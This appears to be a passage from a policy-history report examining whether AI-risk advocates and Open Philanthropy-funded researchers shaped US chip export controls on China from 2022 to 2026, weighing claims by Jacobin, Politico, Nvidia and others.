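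Officials disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. BIS announced that the rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), took this wording as a sign of a split between agencies. The split may help explain why the government's policies were so inconsistent. It had approved the sale of several hundred thousand H200s to Chinese companies, but now wanted to review any foreign data centre that let such companies use more than 758 of them.

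VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* quotes Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, as saying the Huang controversy had driven the rule. That could explain the timing but is less likely to explain the content, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January, and officials could hardly have drafted such a long and technical rule in the week after Huang left.

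Talks with China did not prevent the remote access rule either. In September, Senate Democrats used a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping to press Trump over his dealings with China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day the two presidents were due to meet again in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry said the measures violated understandings between the two countries, and its commerce ministry promised countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

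The administration may not have given up much by tightening the rules. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that other customers were waiting for the chips and total revenue would not suffer. If she was right, the tightening is weaker evidence of a strong security motive than it would be if Jefferies was right.

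In early December 2026, the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) described a system whose rules for China were still recognisably Biden's. The table compares the reasons officials gave for each measure with what the measure restricted.

| Measure | Main reasons given | Who it restricted | Treatment of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction, surveillance | China | None |
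| October 2023 rule | The same, and large models that could help design weapons | China and routes to it | Questions to the public |
| January 2024 proposal | Hackers, possibly helped by AI | All foreign customers of American cloud companies | Reports on the training of certain large models |
| January 2025 Diffusion rule | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations, surveillance, American leadership | Most of the world | Control on the weights of the largest closed models |
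| January 2026 H200 rule | American leadership in AI | China and Macau, less strictly than before | None |
| November 2026 rule | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, military balance | Companies from China and other embargoed countries, and likely routes to them | Weights control removed; recommender systems exempt |

### Keeping a ban and creating one

Three years after October 2023, BIS had not changed the technical limits that define a restricted chip. Its default was still to deny licenses for the most powerful chips, and for exports to Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated. Rivalry with China was reason enough for Trump's officials to keep these restrictions, without any theory about uncontrollable AI.

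The ban's survival does not show that rivalry alone was enough to produce it in 2022. Officials can keep an inherited ban by doing nothing, but they have to defend lifting it to Congress. The people who proposed the ban had to persuade several departments to accept lost sales and possible retaliation for the sake of a technology that few of their colleagues thought important. By 2025, because of ChatGPT, most of that persuasion was no longer needed. Trump's officials would probably have kept much of the ban whether it came from fear of catastrophe, a wish for a technological lead or concern about missiles, so its survival is weak evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

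Trump's two terms make a more useful comparison. His first administration let Chinese companies that were not on the Entity List buy Nvidia's best chips. His second refused to let them buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, even though the company's chief executive had a close relationship with the president. Rivalry with China was intense in both terms, but by the second the ban already existed and almost everyone in Washington believed AI mattered. The spread of that belief supports the view that a belief in AI's importance, which the controls' designers had held unusually early, turned general hostility to China into a policy of withholding chips. The comparison cannot show whether any of the designers also feared an AI that nobody could control, because Trump's officials could believe AI was important without having that fear.

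## Who says AI risk advocates drove the controls, and are they right?

Critics on the left and the right, along with Nvidia, have blamed people who fear an AI catastrophe for American chip policy. They are partly right. A research centre that depended on a donor with that fear employed several of the officials who designed the October 2022 rule, and published ideas they later drew on. But no critic has produced a document or witness showing that the government restricted chips because it shared the fear. Most of the public argument that chip controls make AI safer came after the first rule, and even the companies and groups most concerned with safety have usually argued for controls by citing competition with China.

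A donor can influence a policy by funding the early careers of people who later hold office, by funding research that gives them a plan, or by persuading them to share its reason for wanting the plan. Critics of the controls tend to treat proof of one as proof of all three. Suppose a charity that fears pandemics funds a laboratory, and a former researcher there becomes an official and persuades the defence ministry to stockpile masks in case of a gas attack. The charity funded the official's early career and perhaps the research behind the plan, but the ministry adopted the plan because it feared a gas attack.

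### Jacobin and the CSET alumni

The socialist magazine Jacobin made the boldest claim. In May 2023, its *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the controls. Longtermists think protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks, so many of them worry about human extinction. The article said they feared advanced AI "falling into the hands of authoritarian regimes", which mixes the catastrophic-risk and strategic-lead motives. In February 2024, Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* went further and made a claim about the contents of the October 2022 rule as well as its existence, arguing that the rule "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

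The evidence was the officials' careers and public statements. In September 2020 Matheny urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Khan made a similar case to the Senate in March 2021, and both men soon had White House jobs where they could act on it. Later reporting supports this part of the account. WIRED, for example, describes Chhabra and Matheny telling Estevez over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. "Carefully directed" is still too strong, because CSET's best-known plan would have kept China buying American chips, and the officials abandoned that part of it.

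Jacobin had less evidence about the officials' reasons. It cited the rule's passage about Chinese supercomputers that help design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles as a sign of longtermist influence. But in 2015, four years before CSET opened, BIS had already listed Chinese supercomputing centres over nuclear weapons work.

Khan, one of the rule's designers, made a safety argument in Senate testimony a year and a half before the rule. He urged the United States to look for ways to work with competitors, including China, to "avoid races to the bottom". But he used that argument to support cooperation with China, and justified export controls by the need for democracies to lead in advanced chips and to keep those chips from human rights abusers.

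Jacobin had a political interest in the story, since it opposed the confrontation with China and distrusted effective altruism. CSET's spokesperson has said the centre keeps "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. That may well be true, but CSET's former staff could still have shaped the rule.

### Politico and the fellows

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, is often cited alongside Jacobin, but it was about priorities and rhetoric in Congress, not the origin of the chip ban. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create. The concern was that these fellows would steer Congress towards long-term risks and licences for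 AI developers. Some of the critics quoted, such as the AI researcher Deborah Raji, wanted lawmakers to deal with bias, misinformation and privacy instead. Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story in Fortune on the day BIS released its second chip rule, made it sound a little more sinister by saying that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington".

The fellowships came too late to explain the October 2022 rule. Open Philanthropy set aside money for the first group of fellows in 2022 and was still describing the kinds of candidates it would consider that August, when BIS sent its letters to Nvidia and AMD.

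Fellows could have influenced what came later. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found one whose work at the House Foreign Affairs Committee included "supporting export controls", and another who spent his fellowship at BIS studying whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology. So someone inside BIS was working on a catastrophic-risk question, but a visiting researcher doesn't set an agency's policy, and the newspaper did not connect his work to any rule. A third fellow worked for Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act. Banks's office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Banks would not have needed persuading, since Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes him as a leading China hawk.

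Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. The August 2022 document gives a slightly different impression, because it said the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

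### The Anthropic connection

In a newer version of the charge, the motive for the controls was profit rather than fear of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month. The newspaper stressed that Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time the two men entered government. Anthropic later lobbied to keep chip controls.

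The policy is unlikely to have begun as a favour to Anthropic, because Khan, Flynn and Buchanan published their arguments about chips and compute in 2020 and the company was founded in 2021. Taxpayers, not Moskovitz, ultimately paid Buchanan's salary through the reimbursement. The newspaper itself acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

Buchanan told the newspaper that his whole career had been about keeping the United States ahead of China in AI and making the technology "safe, secure, and trustworthy". He said that in the White House he had answered only to the president and senior staff. His reply shows how one person can hold both concerns, but it doesn't reveal which of them motivated the chip ban.

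David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, pointed to the same connection in March 2026. He had shared a video in which the investor Marc Andreessen accused the Biden administration of trying to centralise control of AI. In a post quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks agreed and added that Biden's AI staff had joined Anthropic "as soon as the admin was over". Chhabra did join the company, and Buchanan advises it. But Anthropic recruited them after they had become known for the controls, so it may have done so simply because it liked their policy. Sacks was also in a long public quarrel with Anthropic, which had opposed a federal attempt to block state AI laws and backed a California transparency law, according to Fortune (2025).

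Sacks's post was about AI regulation in general. When he criticised Biden's chip policy directly, he gave another explanation. In August 2025 he wrote that its "overzealous regulations" rested on the assumption that China could not make enough chips to export any, which is unrelated to fear of AI escaping control. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China that stopping the Chinese military from using advanced AI was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" about the purpose of the controls, and that the real aim was economic competition. Ball had left the government by then and had no obvious reason to protect Biden's officials, so he would probably have said so if he thought fear of AI itself had motivated them.

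### Nvidia and "doomer science fiction"

Nvidia did not at first blame people worried about AI catastrophe, whom their opponents call doomers. When BIS issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, Nvidia praised the first Trump administration for letting American industry "compete and win on merit". It said Biden's rule was "cloaked in the guise of an 'anti-China' measure" and would do nothing for security (Fortune, 2025).

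By September Nvidia had a new explanation for the Diffusion rule, which a spokesperson called "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" (Tom's Hardware, *'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). Nvidia was then fighting the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China and certain other countries. The New York Times (2025) reported that as much as $50 billion in Chinese sales over the next year was at stake, and that Nvidia surprised the Republicans behind the bill by lobbying against it as the product of left-wing paranoia. One of them, Senator Jim Banks, was defending it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "America First amendment".

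Nvidia's charge is about the reasons for the Diffusion rule, and the company offered no evidence for it. The charge has some basis, because risk arguments probably influenced the rule's control on model weights. But Michael Horowitz, who worked on the rule at the Defense Department, explained it differently to The Wire China. He said that by the end of 2024 both parties agreed that the diversion of technology to China was the biggest risk. Nvidia's complaint to the same publication about the earlier controls was that they were too broad and had enriched Huawei.

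Calling supporters of chip controls "doomers" is convenient for Nvidia because it can discredit two groups at once, those who fear powerful AI and those who want America to have it first. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with both. Woodhouse, in *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, quotes him telling CNN in 2025 that he did not think it mattered who got there first. Anyone who sees AI as a normal product will think both groups are overexcited about it.

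Brookings (2026) made this criticism more carefully, arguing that objections to the H200 sales depended on superintelligence being imminent. That is overstated, since Pottinger objected on familiar military grounds. The argument does fit the designers of the 2022 controls, who bet on scaling, though betting on scaling is not the same as fearing catastrophe.

### Compute governance as a source

The technology analyst Paul Triolo makes the most careful of these claims in The Cairo Review, because his essay is mainly about where an idea came from. He names two "wellsprings" of the controls: compute governance, which he says people working on AI alignment popularised, and Washington's enthusiasm for choke points, meaning supplies that a rival needs and cannot easily replace. He adds that former CSET officials "heavily influenced Sullivan's thinking".

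If Triolo is right, safety researchers helped officials see compute as something a government could control, and officials then used the idea against a rival. The researchers would then have influenced the plan but not the reason for adopting it.

Even the influence over the plan is hard to trace. Triolo writes that Bostrom "indirectly seeded" some of the ideas. But in the passage in Triolo's footnotes, Bostrom writes that a small group seems more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power, which gives little support for restricting chips. The second source fits the documents better. Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper is a choke point argument throughout, based on China's dependence on machines from three countries.

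Triolo may have a commercial interest in the subject. *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* identifies him as a partner and head of technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consultancy, and clients of such firms may well have lost business to the controls. But he also complains that the controls damage cooperation on AI safety, so he is not simply hostile to people who worry about AI. Critics with other politics attribute the policy to other origins. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, treats export controls as part of an industrial policy that serves the dominant AI firms, and describes Sullivan as a leading advocate of that policy's economic security logic.

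### RAND's part in the 2023 rule

The best evidence that an organisation concerned with catastrophic risk influenced a chip rule is a remark that Matheny, by then head of RAND, made in October 2023. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an important executive action that the White House was due to take the following week. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October, which puts the meeting shortly after BIS released its October 2023 rule, so Matheny very probably meant that rule.

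Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that spring to study risks from advanced AI and biosecurity. RAND was also closely involved in the executive order. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cited another Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on AI safety and security. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to a Senate panel six weeks earlier. RAND's spokesperson said it had provided only initial recommendations for some provisions.

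Cruz wrote less than two months before a presidential election, and much of his letter accuses RAND of helping to censor conservatives. His charge is about the executive order, so citing it as evidence on the chip controls stretches it. Still, the order and the October 2023 rule share vocabulary about large models with dangerous capabilities, and RAND, which helped with the order, claimed to have informed the rule in the same month. RAND is therefore a plausible source of the parts of the rule that look most like compute governance, such as the question about exempting chips that limit the size of a model.

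The claim is plausible but unproven. Nobody has published the analyses that Matheny had in mind. RAND also does a great deal of conventional military research, so it could have advised BIS on smuggling or Nvidia's workarounds for reasons unrelated to AI risk. As head of RAND, Matheny also had a reason to tell his staff that their work mattered. If RAND had a part in the 2022 rule, the 2023 grants came too late to explain it.

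### When safety became an argument for chip controls

Among people with ties to effective altruism, CSET's researchers were the most visible advocates of restricting chips or chipmaking tools before October 2022, and their reasons were democratic leadership, human rights and military use. In 2023 catastrophic risk became a common subject in Congress, but the people who raised it mostly wanted policies other than chip controls. In April Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI systems, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. Matheny recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Alstott's testimony about existential risks that September led Senator Mitt Romney to speak of "the fright that exists in my soul".

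Licences for AI developers would have applied to American companies too, as one would expect of a policy motivated by catastrophic risk. Congress did not enact them, and BIS limited its binding rules to exports. Members of the supposed network also disagreed about the proposal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners".

AI companies did not visibly support the first chip rules. A late 2025 opinion column in The Washington Post, *Trump’s Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, noted that hardly any companies had publicly backed the earlier waves of controls, even those that gained when Chinese competitors lost access to technology. By March 2025, companies seemed to have tacitly accepted the controls. When the Trump administration asked for views on its AI strategy, no major technology company proposed that China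 should get leading American chips, according to Phenomenal World (2025).

Anthropic has made the fullest case of any company for the controls. In a late 2024 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a coalition of democracies gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI, partly by delaying its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that joined it. In March 2025 the company asked the government to test AI systems for national security dangers and to keep strict chip controls. Two months later Clark said DeepSeek was not a threat but might become "a closer competitor" if it had unlimited compute. The Cairo Review quotes or describes all three statements.

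Amodei was more dramatic at Davos in January 2026, comparing the H200 sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* reports that he was imagining up to 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, all "under the control of one country or another". His worry there was about who would control the AI. He did not mention the possibility that nobody might be able to control it, though his company, Anthropic, was founded on that concern. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the controls, since Chinese developers compete with it. But criticising Nvidia's sales carried some commercial risk, because Nvidia supplies Anthropic with chips and had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in it.

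Safety groups made a similar choice. Brad Carson, who leads the AI safeguards group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the GAIN AI Act "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security" in a statement quoted by Gizmodo. A China hawk would use those terms, and David Feith, who had run technology policy on Trump's National Security Council, used nearly the same ones when he told the Senate that export controls preserve America's technological, economic and security advantages (Feith 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). Advocates who privately care most about catastrophe have good reason to talk this way to a Republican Congress, so their words are a poor guide to their motives, though they do show which argument the advocates expected to persuade legislators.

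Officials later used export controls because an AI model itself seemed dangerous, but that was in June 2026 and against an American company. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday, and it was offline by Friday, after BIS sent a private letter restricting access by foreigners, including those inside the United States. The government was apparently worried that users could get round the model's safeguards, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, which joked that the administration had caught "the AI safety bug". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter while Sacks was stepping back from daily work on AI, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

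The full letter is not public, so the government's exact reasons are uncertain. It is still a useful comparison for the chip rules, because nothing in the October 2022 rule resembles it. BIS acted against a San Francisco developer because of what one model could do, under an administration that had spent two years mocking such worries. The letter also covered foreign engineers at American companies, whom Biden's officials had generally exempted.

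After that, commentators began to connect AI's dangers with chip sales more often. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* expected a push for tighter controls on China as people who want faster AI development lost influence. In November, Talking Points Memo's *Are Tighter Export Controls Coming for NVIDIA Processors?* argued that it makes no sense to sell China the hardware if America is accepting a risk of catastrophe because slowing down might let China catch up. That argument depends on AI being dangerous, though the writer admitted being new to the subject. The same fear can also support the opposite policy. The Hindustan Times column *The Jensen Huang Panic* observed that worry about unmanageable machine intelligence had spread well beyond "Silicon Valley's doom squad", and that foreign policy journals were calling on the United States and China to manage AI together.

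### People, plans and reasons

The critics' strongest evidence concerns the people involved. Open Philanthropy provided most of CSET's funding, and former CSET staff were central to the White House group that designed the first rule. But by 2023, officials with no connection to effective altruism also wanted strict limits. That year, according to one of the people The Wire China interviewed, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the A800, and three other departments joined the White House in rejecting the idea.

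The critics are about half right about the plan's origins. CSET's researchers supplied much of the thinking about choke points and compute, but the congressional commission on AI also recommended controls, and the legal tools came from the campaign against Huawei.

The critics have almost no evidence that concern about AI risk was the reason for the controls. Jacobin inferred it from the officials' former employer, Nvidia only asserted it, and Khan's remark about races to the bottom was not an argument for export controls.

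Fear of catastrophe could still have been an indirect cause. Open Philanthropy funded CSET partly because it worried about advanced AI. Without that funding, Buchanan, Khan and Chhabra might have been working on other subjects in 2020, and the chip ban might have come later or been weaker. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that many of its grantees in AI policy "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks". He was defending Open Philanthropy against the charge of influence, but a donor's fear could help to produce a policy that the people who wrote it wanted for other reasons.
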